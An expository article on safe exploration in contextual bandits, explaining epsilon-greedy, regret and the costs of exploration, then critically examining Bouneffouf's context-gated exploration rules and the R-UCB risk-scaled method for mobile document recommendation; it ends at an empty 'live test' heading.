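# Suppressing exploration in high-stakes contexts: context-gated epsilon-greedy bandits and safe exploration

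## Exploration and why it can do harm

In machine learning, exploration means trying an action to find out how good it is. A system that learns from its own experience has to explore to some extent, because it gets feedback only on the actions it takes. Some trials will go badly, and at the wrong moment a bad trial can hurt someone. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial without causing unacceptable harm in the process. One of the simplest proposals is to stop exploring whenever the situation looks dangerous. It came from work on bandit problems, which are among the most basic settings in which a system has to choose between learning more and using what it knows.

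### Bandits, contexts and regret

The multi-armed bandit is named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one action and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that action's probability distribution. The distributions stay fixed, and the algorithm doesn't know them at the start. For example, when a news site chooses a headline for each visitor, the headlines are the actions, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Bandits were originally applied to designing medical trials that would yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

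The algorithm observes only the reward of the action it chose. If the site shows headline A, the algorithm learns nothing about whether the same visitor would have clicked on headline B. Exploitation means choosing the action that currently looks best, and a round used for exploitation can't also be used for exploration.

In a contextual bandit, the algorithm observes a context before each choice. For the news site, the context might be the visitor's location and demographics. An action that is excellent in one context can be terrible in another, so the algorithm has to learn a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each context. Any scheme for exploring less when the stakes are high needs a context, because without one the algorithm can't distinguish a dangerous round from a harmless one.

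The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If μ(a) is the average reward of action a, μ* is the average reward of the best action, and aₜ is the action chosen in round t, then

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the best headline gets clicks from 10% of visitors and the site shows 1,000 of them a headline that gets 6%. The regret is 40 clicks. In a contextual bandit, regret is measured against the best action for each context. Some regret is unavoidable, so theorists ask how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the algorithm learns. If it grows in proportion to T, the algorithm keeps losing at a steady rate.

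Pure exploitation can fail in that way. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. Suppose the algorithm tries each action once and then always chooses the one with the higher average reward. With probability 1/4, the single trial of action 2 gives 0, its average stays at 0, and the algorithm never tries it again. The algorithm then loses about 2,500 units of reward over 10,000 rounds.

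### Epsilon-greedy exploration

The simplest repair is to force the algorithm to keep trying things. The ε-greedy algorithm (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) does this with a single number between 0 and 1. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute the average reward so far for each action (or, in a contextual bandit, each action's predicted reward in the present context).
2. With probability 1 − ε, choose the action with the highest estimate.
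3. With probability ε, choose one of the K actions at random, each with equal probability.
4. Observe the reward and update the estimate.

The random draw can also pick the action that already looks best, so that action is chosen with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each of the others with probability ε/K.

A fixed ε guarantees that the estimates keep improving, but the algorithm also goes on making random choices long after they have stopped being useful, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Explore-first, also known as explore-then-commit, tries every action N times, picks the winner, and stays with it. With a good choice of N, its regret grows roughly like T^(2/3), though Slivkins calls its performance during the exploration phase "just terrible". A decreasing schedule spreads the random trials out and makes them rarer over time. If ε in round t is about t^(−1/3), the algorithm explores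 in one round out of ten by round 1,000 and one out of a hundred by round 1,000,000, and its regret at every point is of the same order as that of a well-tuned explore-first.

A faster schedule, in which ε shrinks like 1/t, reduces regret to logarithmic growth, but the designer has to set a constant just below the gap in mean reward between the best action and the runner-up, which is part of what the algorithm is meant to learn. Performance drops quickly when that constant is a poor guess, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). Decreasing ε may not matter much in practice. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) cites an earlier empirical study that found no practical advantage in it, and uses fixed values in its own experiments.

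Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to each action's estimated reward and choose the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions the algorithm has tried less, so exploration favors uncertain actions, whereas ε-greedy explores at random. With K actions and T rounds, the worst-case regret of UCB methods grows like √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, which is close to the best any algorithm can guarantee.

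Despite this, ε-greedy is still in use. Che, McInerney and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that production recommender systems often use uniform random exploration because it is easy to engineer and works with whatever prediction model the company already has. They also found that random exploration on a well-chosen schedule can beat more sophisticated methods over short horizons when the model updates in batches. But practitioners frequently set the exploration rate ad hoc or by precedent.

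### One harmful action among ten

Suppose one of the K actions is harmful. In each round the algorithm explores with probability ε, and when it explores, it picks the harmful action with probability 1/K. Over T rounds, exploration alone picks that action about εT/K times, or about 100 times if ε = 0.1, K = 10 and T = 10,000.

Learning does not reduce how often the algorithm explores the harmful action. After 5,000 rounds, the action has gone wrong about 50 times and its estimated reward is about as low as it can get, but the next 5,000 rounds will still add about 50 more failures because the random draw ignores the estimates. Foster and Rakhlin's proof that ε-greedy works relies on this continued sampling, which gives every action enough samples for its average reward to settle near the true value. But *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues,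 2021) lists it as a fault, because methods that explore at random can select unsafe actions repeatedly, which matters most in physical systems such as robots.

The variants change when the harm occurs more than they reduce it. Explore-first with the same budget of 1,000 exploratory rounds also picks the harmful action 100 times, all in the first tenth of the run. A schedule of t^(−1/3) picks it about 70 times. UCB should do better, because a few samples are enough to identify an action that is much worse than the rest, but standard UCB still begins by trying every action once.

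So far, those 100 mistakes have all caused the same loss. Suppose instead that 1% of rounds happen in critical contexts, where a bad action would do too much harm to risk for the sake of learning, and that the harmful action causes a loss of 1 unit in an ordinary context and 1,000 in a critical one.

| | Ordinary contexts | Critical contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 9,900 | 100 |
| Cost of the harmful action | 1 | 1,000 |
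| Expected harmful picks from exploration | 99 | 1 |
| Expected loss | 99 | 1,000 |

About 90% of the expected loss comes from 1% of the rounds. The expected number of mistaken picks during the run is one, which means a 63% chance of making at least one.

Lowering ε in every context reduces the harm but also gives up most of the exploration. To bring the total expected loss from 1,099 down to 99, the designer would have to cut ε from 0.1 to about 0.009, which leaves 90 exploratory rounds out of 10,000. Switching exploration off only in the critical contexts achieves the same reduction and leaves 990. A decreasing schedule doesn't help much either, because it lowers ε by round number regardless of context, and a critical context can appear in round 3, when ε is near its highest.

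The numbers are invented, but real interventions differ in this way. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025), a paper on trials of health apps that send phone prompts, contrasts a reminder to stand up with a suggestion to take a longer walk, which may interfere with someone's work. It advises trial designers to consider lowering the exploration rate further in higher-risk settings. The arithmetic above also depends on the generous assumptions that the designer knows which rounds are critical and that the algorithm can do without what it would have learned in them.

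### Three complaints about exploration

People object to exploration for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Exploration sacrifices reward, and regret measures that loss. The loss depends mostly on how much the algorithm explores, since too much exploration makes losses pile up and too little makes the algorithm settle on the wrong action. It also depends on where the exploration happens. Standard bandit theory counts regret from the first round, but *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that engineers often calibrate a robot in a laboratory, or try a new ranking algorithm on a small test group, with negligible loss before deployment. A better exploration schedule would be enough if average loss were the only objection to exploration.

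Exploration also affects people who did not choose it. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, describe exploring on people as sacrificing one person's well-being for the possible benefit of others later. Their example is a drug trial that knowingly assigns a patient the treatment doctors currently think is worse, to strengthen the statistical evidence. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as an externality, a burden that future users impose on the present one. Regret doesn't measure this, because it adds up rewards over rounds without recording who was there in each round.

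Exploration can also burden some groups more than others. Raghavan and colleagues construct a case, loosely modelled on driving directions, in which a standard UCB-type algorithm serves a minority well when it learns only from their data, but their regret grows like √T once the majority's data is included. In a slight variation of the case, the majority's presence helps the minority instead. However, *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) calls a counterexample of this kind somewhat pathological, an artefact of fixing the number of rounds to suit the instance, and argues that the harm vanishes as the number of rounds grows without limit. Even if the harm becomes negligible for a company with millions of users, people who arrive early may still bear it.

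Exploration also raises the issue of consent. Bioethicists drew up the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report for medical research after notorious abuses. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people with no comparable institutional check.

Pure exploitation can also do harm. A lender that never lends to a certain sort of applicant never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. Kannan and colleagues note that other researchers have blamed a lack of exploration for unfairness in predictive policing, where the algorithm receives crime data only from the places to which it sends officers. But they also show that when rewards are a linear function of the context and the contexts carry a little random variation, an algorithm that only exploits still learns, with regret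 growing like √T. If each action has its own unknown parameters, the algorithm first needs a modest number of examples of each action. So in some systems, the variety among users makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. The result depends on the linear model and on that variety, and it would be rash to count on either in a rare and dangerous context.

The third complaint is that exploration may cause irreversible mistakes, whose harm no later good choice can make up for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn to fly. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, trace the difficulty to the assumption in nearly all of the theory, often made by bounding the rewards, that the learner can recover from any error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can never lose more than 1 in a single round, and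 a long enough run of good rounds makes any early loss negligible on average. But no number of good rounds makes a fatal car crash negligible. For mistakes like that, even a low rate of random exploration is too high if the run is long enough.

All three complaints grow stronger as the stakes in a round rise, but ε-greedy with a single ε explores at the same rate in every round. In 2012, researchers proposed a rule for mobile recommender systems that stops random exploration when the current context closely resembles one on a list of critical contexts. The table above made such a rule look easy because it marked the critical rounds, but a deployed system has only the context to go on. Should it explore less when more is at stake, and can it tell when that is?

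## The rule that stops exploring in critical contexts

Under the 2012 rule, experts list the critical contexts, and the system explores less the more closely a new context resembles those on the list. Bouneffouf, Bouzeghoub and Gançarski presented an early version, called contextual-ε-greedy, in *Considering the High Level Critical Situations in Context-Aware Recommender Systems* at a workshop in Istanbul in August 2012. *Recommandation mobile, sensible au contexte de contenus évolutifs* (Bouneffouf, 2014) gives a fuller account in French, with a smoother formula.

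The intended users were salespeople who read their companies' documents in a smartphone application. Each document is an action and clicks are the reward, as in the headline example, so a document's average reward is its click rate, the share of recommendations that led to a click. Old documents expire and new ones arrive, so Bouneffouf and colleagues doubted both explore-first and a steadily decreasing ε. A system that has finished exploring learns nothing about documents added later. If exploration has to continue indefinitely, the remaining choice is when to do it. A useless suggestion does less harm when a salesperson is on holiday than when they are meeting a client.

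### Turning a lunch into a context

In Bouneffouf's example, the phone supplies a GPS reading of 48.89, 2.23, the date 1 October 2012, and a calendar entry for a meeting with Paul Gerard. Even similar situations would rarely match on such raw data, so the system translates each item into a concept from an ontology, here a tree of categories running from general to specific. A mapping service converts the coordinates into an address, which the location tree might class as a restaurant. The time tree has categories such as workday, holiday and lunch break. The social tree classes Gerard as a client, a colleague or a manager, and may also record what sort of client he is. The result is a triple of location, time and company, such as (restaurant, workday, financial client).

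Critical contexts take the same form. Bouneffouf defines them as contexts in which the user needs the best recommendation available, and he has an expert in the field list them. In this study, the salespeople themselves regarded a business lunch (restaurant, midday, client) and a meeting with the boss (company, morning, manager) as critical, but not being at home or on holiday with friends.

The harm in question is mild. *R-UCB* (Bouneffouf, 2014), which presents a later version that grades contexts by risk, describes the danger as users losing time on a document that doesn't interest them at that moment. "Critical" here means something like "a time when an irrelevant recommendation would be annoying", so the rule's results with salespeople are weak evidence about how it would work with robots or drugs.

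### Measuring similarity

To compare two concepts, the system finds their nearest common ancestor, which is the most specific category that contains them both, and computes

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{2\times \mathrm{depth}(\text{nearest common ancestor})}{\mathrm{depth}(x)+\mathrm{depth}(y)}.$$

The depth of a concept is the number of nodes on the path from it up to the root of the tree, so the root has depth 1. Identical concepts score 1. Two sister categories at depth 3, such as two kinds of client, share an ancestor at depth 2, so they score 4/6, or about 0.67. Sisters at depth 5 score 8/10, because the category they share is narrower. Concepts that share only the root score low, but never 0. Bouneffouf and colleagues took the measure from a 1994 paper by Wu and Palmer on the meanings of verbs.

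The system adds the scores for location, time and company to get a total from 0 to 3. All three dimensions have equal weight in the French paper, but the workshop version gave more weight to dimensions that had matched well in earlier recommendations. The system computes this total for every entry on the critical list and keeps the highest, s, as the similarity to the nearest critical context.

### From similarity to exploration rate

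The exploration rate then depends on s and on the threshold B:

$$\varepsilon=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\ge B,\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{s}{B} & \text{if } s<B.\end{cases}$$

Bouneffouf set B at 2.4, an average similarity of 0.8 per dimension. In this example, the critical list has a single entry, (restaurant, workday, financial client). The table shows the calculation of ε for two new contexts, a lunch with a telecom client and a holiday at home with a friend. It uses small, invented trees in which restaurant, both kinds of client and friend are at depth 3, and home, workday and holiday are at depth 2.

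| Dimension | Entry on the list | Client lunch | Similarity | Holiday at home | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | restaurant | restaurant | 1 | home | 2·1/(3+2) = 0.40 |
| Time | workday | workday | 1 | holiday | 2·1/(2+2) = 0.50 |
| Company | financial client | telecom client | 2·2/(3+3) = 0.67 | friend | 2·1/(3+3) = 0.33 |
| Total (s) | | | 2.67 | | 1.23 |
| ε when B = 2.4 | | | 0 | | 1 − 1.23/2.4 ≈ 0.49 |

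The rule suppresses exploration in a few contexts, such as the client lunch, where the system only exploits. Elsewhere the system explores heavily. On holiday, it makes about half its recommendations at random, well above the rate of 0.1 in the earlier example of one harmful action among ten.

The holiday's exploration rate is also close to the maximum. Even unrelated concepts share the root, so s never reaches 0 and ε never reaches 1. In trees as shallow as these, ε can hardly exceed 0.5. A context unlike anything on the list gets the highest rate, whether it is harmless or just unfamiliar.

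Exploration resumes gradually once the similarity s falls below the threshold B. If the telecom client's lunch moves from a restaurant to a café, a sister category, s drops to 2.33, just under B. The system now counts the context as non-critical, but ε is only 0.03. Each further drop of 0.1 in s adds about 0.04 to ε. A small error in B therefore does little harm in any one round. B mostly controls how quickly exploration returns as contexts become less like the ones on the list.

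The workshop version did switch between two values of ε. It used ε = 0 if the most similar past context was on the critical list, and otherwise a fixed ε chosen in advance by trying several values. B had a different use in that version, where the system made no recommendation unless some past context had a similarity of at least B. Bouneffouf and colleagues set B to 2.4 for that use, and the French paper gives the same value for B's new use.

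When a context reaches the threshold, the system adds it to the critical list. For example, once one lunch with a telecom client reaches the threshold, the system treats such lunches as critical in their own right, even if an expert would have disagreed.

### Where the random documents come from

The critical list determines only the exploration rate. To decide which documents it can recommend, the system does a second lookup, this time among all the user's past contexts. A full round goes like this:

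1. Find the past context most similar to the present one and retrieve the documents recorded for it, with their click rates.
2. Find the most similar entry on the critical list and compute ε from the formula.
3. Fill ten places. For each place, take the document with the highest click rate among those not yet chosen (with probability 1 − ε) or a random one of them (with probability ε).
4. Record which documents the user clicked on. If the present context is identical to the past one, update that record, and otherwise store the present context as a new case.

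Step 3 draws random documents only from the set retrieved in step 1. If the company has 10,000 documents and 40 of them are recorded for the most similar past context, the system explores only among those 40. This makes each random choice less risky, because a document the user has already encountered in similar circumstances is unlikely to be badly out of place.

It also makes the exploration less useful. As the formula stands, the system can't recommend a new document, because no past context includes it. The records do include documents that users opened while browsing on their own, so presumably new ones get in that way. Still, the limitation is odd in an algorithm meant to keep up with changing content.

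*The Impact of Situation Clustering in Contextual-Bandit Algorithm for Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (Bouneffouf, 2013) gives pseudo-code for a variant of the algorithm in which the system makes a fresh random draw for each of the ten places in the list. With ε = 0.49, about five of the ten documents are random. With ε = 0.03, as at the café lunch, each document is unlikely to be random, but the chance that the list contains at least one random document is still about 25%.

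### The evaluation

The data came from Nomalys, the French company behind the smartphone application. Over 18 months it logged 178,369 contexts and 2,759,283 records of people using documents, or about 15 per context.

To choose B, Bouneffouf took a random sample of about 0.1% of the contexts, which would be about 180, and grouped similar ones by hand. Bouneffouf then checked how well the similarity measure reproduced those groups at thresholds between 0 and 3. Precision was highest, at 0.849, when B was 2.4. In the 2013 paper, Bouneffouf reports the same threshold and precision but gives the sample as 1,783 contexts and calls it 10% of the total, when it is 1%. Either way, the threshold depends on a fairly small set of human judgments.

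More important, those were judgments about which contexts are alike. Nobody checked whether salespeople would call the contexts scoring above 2.4 against the critical list critical. A single precision figure also combines two errors with very different consequences. Failing to flag a client lunch as critical exposes the user to random documents, while a false alarm only reduces learning somewhat. In *R-UCB*, Bouneffouf acknowledges that false alarms are tolerable and misses may not be, but he again picks the threshold with the best overall accuracy.

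For the main test, Bouneffouf drew 10,000 contexts at random from the log and ran each algorithm on them offline, with ten recommendations per context. Every 1,000 iterations he computed the average click rate. The competitors were:

- pure exploitation, as the reference point
- ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.5 and at 0.9
- explore-first
- a decreasing schedule, in which ε started at 0.99 and fell by 0.01 every 100 iterations
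- EG, short for exponentiated gradient, which chooses among candidate values of ε and favors the ones that have led to clicks

Pure exploitation improved fastest over the first 2,000 iterations, and then all the exploring algorithms overtook it. Contextual-ε-greedy ended with about twice the click rate of pure exploitation.

It is harder to tell how the rule compared with the other exploring algorithms, because Bouneffouf contradicts himself. He writes that it performed worse overall than the decreasing schedule, which ignores context, and two sentences later that it outperformed every algorithm in the study. The first statement is probably a mistake. *R-UCB* has a nearly identical passage in which the disappointing algorithm is a version of EG, so the wrong name may have ended up in the French text. The French passage also equates a falling ε with more exploration, when a falling ε means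 less. If the first statement is a mistake, the rule performed best.

### What doubling the click rate proves

Even if the favorable reading is right and the rule doubles the click rate of pure exploitation, that result is mostly evidence for exploring. In a critical context, both methods recommend the documents with the highest click rates so far, so any advantage of the rule must come from what the system learned by exploring in other contexts. Testing whether it helps to stop exploring in critical contexts requires comparing the rule with a version that explores there too.

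In the workshop paper, Bouneffouf and colleagues compared contextual-ε-greedy with and without the critical list at a range of values of ε. The version with the list got more clicks, with a small gain when ε was low and a larger one when ε was high. They concluded that taking critical contexts into account improves recommendations.

The gains may also come simply from exploring less overall. If a share c of rounds is critical and the system never explores in them, a nominal rate of ε becomes an average rate of (1 − c)ε. With c = 0.3 and ε = 0.9, the average is 0.63. Both versions explore far too much at such rates, as the authors observe of large values of ε, so almost any reduction would bring in more clicks, whichever rounds the system spared. The gains were largest at the highest rates, as one would expect if the list worked simply by lowering the average.

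The same worry applies to the French evaluation. The fixed rates of 0.5 and 0.9 are very high, and the decreasing schedule averages about 0.5 over the 10,000 iterations. In trees as shallow as the invented ones above, contextual-ε-greedy would explore less than a policy with a fixed rate of 0.5 in nearly every round, and might outperform it for that reason alone. Bouneffouf doesn't report the average exploration rate of contextual-ε-greedy. An easy control would have been to shuffle the exploration rates that the rule produced at random among the contexts and see whether the click rate fell. ASmaller click rate would indicate that the timing of exploration matters, while an unchanged one would suggest that the rule is just an indirect way of choosing a lower ε.

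The tests may have been unfair to the rule. Decreasing schedules were rejected because documents come and go, yet the workshop paper and the 2013 paper both describe tests with a fixed collection of 10,000 documents. A decreasing schedule does well in those conditions because early findings stay true. A rule that keeps exploring might have had a larger advantage with a collection that changed every week.

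### Clicks as a measure of harm

Even if the rule clearly increased clicks, that would not settle whether it is safer. Bouneffouf and colleagues' algorithm accounts for differences in stakes, but their evaluation gives a click the same reward in every context. A useless document shown during a client lunch therefore lowers the score no more than one shown on the beach, even though the argument for the rule is that it does more harm at the lunch.

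Averaging over all contexts further hides what happens in the critical ones. Suppose 1% of contexts are critical and the click rate is 10% everywhere. If the rule doubled the click rate in critical contexts to 20% and changed nothing else, the overall average would rise only to 10.1%, a change too small to notice on a graph. The average would also hide any harm the rule did at client lunches. Neither the workshop paper nor the French one reports separate results for critical contexts or the number of random documents the rule kept out of them. That number would have been the most direct measure of what the rule is for, and the simulation could have recorded it with no extra effort.

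The tests were offline, so no salesperson received a bad suggestion or could report being annoyed by one. The log also covers only what people did with the documents they saw. The 2013 pseudo-code computes the click rate as clicks divided by displays and has no step for estimating how a user would have reacted to a document that never appeared in that context. For that study and the workshop paper, Bouneffouf and colleagues also kept only the 3,000 contexts that each occurred more than 100 times, to make the statistics meaningful. That is sensible for estimating click rates, but it removes the rare contexts, where a system has the least experience to exploit and an expert is most likely to have forgotten to list something.

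The case for the rule therefore rests more on the argument for it than on the experiments. The rule is defined to make no random recommendations in any context that scores above the threshold, so that much needs no trial to confirm. Whether the user is better off is less certain, because a system that never explores at client lunches has to rely on the click rates it already has for them. Bouneffouf later moved away from banning exploration completely. In *R-UCB* he keeps a small amount even in critical contexts, because he argues that the choice of documents there would otherwise get worse, and he reports click rates separately for each level of risk.

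## Setting the exploration rate by degree of risk

R-UCB, the later version that keeps some exploration in critical contexts, replaces the ban with a sliding scale. The system gives each context a risk score R, meant to lie between 0 and 1, and then sets

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\max}-R\,(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min}).$$

The exploration rate falls linearly with risk, R, from ε_max in a context with no risk to ε_min in the riskiest. Bouneffouf set ε_max at 0.5 and ε_min at 0.1, so a context with R = 0.5 has an exploration rate of 0.3. The exploration floor, ε_min, applies even in critical contexts.

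### Why the floor is above zero

Bouneffouf chose both limits by experiment, running the underlying algorithm at various fixed rates on half of the critical contexts in his data. Clicks fell when ε was below 0.1, which he attributes to the system failing to find interesting documents, and when ε was above 0.5, because the system recommended too many documents at random. By that measure, people in critical contexts were better off with a system that sometimes tried something new. He also classed 43% of the contexts in the data as risky, so banning random exploration in all of them would have stopped it in nearly half of the system's use.

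Because he tuned both limits on critical contexts, he had no separate evidence about how much to explore in ordinary ones. A floor of 0.1 is also not very low. In the earlier example with one harmful action among ten, exploring at a rate of 0.1 produced an expected loss of 1,000 in the critical contexts, and R-UCB would incur all of that loss. In a list of ten recommendations, this rate means one random document on average and a 65% chance of at least one. With these settings, R-UCB always explores at random at least as much as a system with a fixed ε of 0.1, so the fixed rate would be at least as good at avoiding random documents at client lunches. Any advantage of R-UCB has to come from learning more in the safer contexts.

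There is a second source of exploration, which ε doesn't control. When R-UCB isn't choosing at random, it picks the document with the highest upper confidence bound, computed as

$$b(d)=r(d)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n(d)}},$$

where r(d) is the document's click rate, n(d) is the number of times the system has recommended it, and t is the round. Suppose that by round 1,000 the system has recommended document A 100 times with a click rate of 10%, and document B 10 times with no clicks at all. A scores 0.10 + 0.37 = 0.47 and B scores 0 + 1.18 = 1.18, so the system recommends B. That is how UCB is supposed to work, but it is an odd thing to call exploitation at a client lunch. Even with ε = 0, R-UCB would go on trying documents about which it knows little.

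In an earlier version of R-UCB, described in *Risk-Aware Recommender Systems* (2013), Bouneffouf, Bouzeghoub and Gançarski proposed making exploration in critical contexts less random by borrowing documents that had done well in the most similar non-critical context. But the pseudo-code rarely does this. With ε_min = 0.1, the conditions as printed select a borrowed document for about one place in 200 and a random one for about one in 10. The printed formula for ε also mistakenly subtracts R(1 − ε_min) instead of R(ε_max − ε_min), which gives a negative probability once R exceeds 0.56. The 2014 version corrects the formula and drops the borrowing.

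### Risk from concepts

The exploration rate now depends on R, a weighted sum of three scores. The first comes from the concepts that make up a context. An expert gives each concept a risk level from 0 to 1. For example, "client" might get 0.9 and "friend" 0.1. The system multiplies the risk level in each dimension (location, time and company) by a weight and adds the results. The weight is the average risk level for that dimension across the list of critical contexts, so if company usually makes a context critical, it counts for more.

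An expert can rate individual concepts without foreseeing every combination in which they might occur, as a list of whole contexts would require. But a sum over the dimensions poorly represents a danger that depends on only one of them. The list of critical contexts that Bouneffouf and colleagues used, with a commercial manager as the expert, included any meeting with a client, whatever the place or time. Suppose "client" has a risk level of 1 and full weight, and the place and time have no risk. The 2013 version divides the sum by three, so the score is only 0.33. If R depended on nothing else, the system would explore at a rate of 0.37 in a context the expert had called critical.

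The 2014 version leaves out the division by three. A client meeting then scores 1, but a context with three risky concepts can score well above 1, which could push ε below the formula's intended minimum.

### Risk from similarity

The second score uses the same similarity measure as the earlier rule, except that the system averages the three dimensions instead of adding them, so similarity s runs from 0 to 1. With a threshold B, the score is

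$$R_m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\ge B,\\[2pt] 1-B+s & \text{if } s<B.\end{cases}$$

Bouneffouf set B at 0.7. If similarity were the only source of risk, a context with s = 0 would have R = 1 − 0.7 + 0 = 0.3 and ε = 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.38, so ε could not reach its maximum of 0.5. The table applies the formula to the contexts from the previous section, where the only entry in the critical list was a lunch with a financial client.

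| Context | Average similarity | ε under the earlier rule | R from similarity | ε under R-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Holiday at home with a friend | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Café lunch with a telecom client | 0.78 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Restaurant lunch with a telecom client | 0.89 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Compared with the earlier rule, R-UCB explores more at the lunches and much less on holiday. Its exploration rate covers a much narrower range here than the nominal 0.1 to 0.5, again because the trees are so shallow. The holiday rate is only about twice the lunch rate.

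Another difference is that the earlier rule compared a context with the nearest entry on the critical list, whereas R-UCB compares it with one central entry, the one with the highest average similarity to all the others. Using a central entry works if the critical contexts are all similar, but an expert may well list quite different ones.

Suppose the expert's list contains lunches with a financial client and a telecom client, plus an urgent call from the manager while the user is at home on holiday. One of the lunches is the central entry. When the manager calls, the context exactly matches an entry on the list, so the earlier rule would set ε to 0. R-UCB instead compares the call with the central lunch. If managers and clients are in separate branches of the company tree, the similarity is 0.41, and R-UCB explores at a rate of 0.22, the same as for a holiday at home with a friend, even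 though the expert listed the call.

Comparing each new context with the whole list would avoid this, and so would using several centers. Bouneffouf had already built a system with several centers in 2013 to speed up the search through past contexts. It sorts them into clusters with k-means, a standard method that alternates between assigning each item to its nearest center and recalculating the centers. It then finds the center nearest to the new context and searches only that cluster. Applying the same method to the critical list could put client lunches and calls from the manager in separate clusters.

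### Risk from low click rates

The third score treats a low click rate as a sign of danger. Bouneffouf calls it risk computed from the variance of the reward, but the score mainly depends on how often people click. The system takes the average click rate across contexts and subtracts twice its spread to get a cutoff, v. A context with a click rate c at or below v gets the maximum score of 1, and above the cutoff the score is

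$$R_v=1-\frac{c-v}{1-v}.$$

Suppose the average click rate is 10% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, which puts the cutoff at 4%. An average context then scores 0.94, and an unusually popular one with a click rate of 16% still scores 0.88. The score reaches 0 only if people click on everything. So unless click rates are high, this part adds nearly the same risk to every context and does little to identify the dangerous ones.

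Low click rates are also a doubtful sign of danger. People may ignore recommendations because they are in a meeting, but also because the recommendations are bad or they have seen them all before. Bouneffouf (2014) later observed in *Freshness-Aware Thompson Sampling* that users get bored when a system repeats the same few documents. R-UCB could make this boredom worse, because fewer clicks raise the risk score, which reduces exploration and leaves the user with even more of the same documents. Yet the system most needs to try other documents when all the known ones are bad. Conversely, a salesperson who urgently needs a price list during a negotiation may click a lot, which would lower the risk score when a bad recommendation does real damage.

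### Adding the scores together

Bouneffouf chose the weights for the three scores by offline evaluation but doesn't report their values. In any weighted average, low scores can offset a high one. If a context matches the central critical entry exactly but scores 0.3 on each of the other two parts, equal weights give R = 0.53 and ε = 0.29. Taking the highest of the three scores would be more cautious, since one high score would be enough to keep exploration low.

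The risk levels also change with use. After each recommendation, the system averages the latest risk scores into those of the context and its concepts. Click rates can therefore gradually shift an expert's initial judgment that clients are risky. That makes sense if the expert was guessing, but less so if the danger is rare and the expert knows about it from a source other than the click log.

On the actual data, the combined score ranked contexts plausibly. Contexts scoring above 0.8 were mostly at the office, those from 0.6 to 0.8 were mainly business lunches, and home and holidays scored lower. A typical holiday, with R between 0.2 and 0.4, would get an exploration rate of 0.34 to 0.42, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 at the office. Women had fewer high-risk contexts than men, and users aged 20 to 35 had few, so R-UCB would tend to send these groups more random documents, a mild inequality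 in exploration.

Bouneffouf also reports, as an interesting finding, that people click very little in high-risk contexts, and he suggests making fewer recommendations there. But he defines high risk partly by low click rates, so some of that relationship follows from his definition.

### The offline results

Bouneffouf chose the threshold by the same method as before, this time with 891 hand-grouped contexts. Accuracy was highest, at 0.769, with B = 0.7, whereas the earlier threshold is equivalent to 0.8 on this scale. Since the measure is otherwise the same, the difference suggests that the best threshold depends a good deal on which contexts are in the sample and how they are grouped.

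The data for R-UCB consist of 356,738 contexts and 5,518,566 records of people using documents. Both figures are exactly double those Bouneffouf gives for the earlier study, but the stated duration is 2 months, compared with 18 for the earlier study. He doesn't explain how the two sets of figures are related, so it would be unwise to count the offline results as evidence from a fresh dataset.

The main offline test drew on 100,000 cases and ran for 10,000 iterations, with ten recommendations in each. R-UCB ended with twice the click rate of pure exploitation. The next best method, VDBE-UCB, which explores more where its estimates are still fluctuating, reached 1.5 times the rate of pure exploitation. R-UCB also beat fixed exploration rates of 0.1 and 0.5 and a decreasing schedule. The comparison with 0.1 is more informative than any fixed-rate comparison in the earlier study, because someone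 might sensibly choose that rate.

The earlier rule had also doubled the click rate of pure exploitation, but Bouneffouf didn't test R-UCB against it or try R-UCB with the floor set to 0. So the offline comparison can't show whether the floor or the extra risk scores improved anything.

When Bouneffouf broke down the click rates by level of risk, R-UCB came first at every level, and its lead grew as the risk increased. In high-risk contexts, a fixed rate of 0.1 also beat a fixed rate of 0.5, which supports the idea of exploring less there. The size of R-UCB's lead is harder to explain, because its exploration rate in the riskiest group is between 0.10 and 0.18, so it should behave almost exactly like a fixed rate of 0.1. It might have learned more from exploring in safer contexts, which is how he explains its overall success. But he describes running the algorithms on the groups of contexts,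 and if he ran each group separately, there were no safer contexts to learn from.

### The live test

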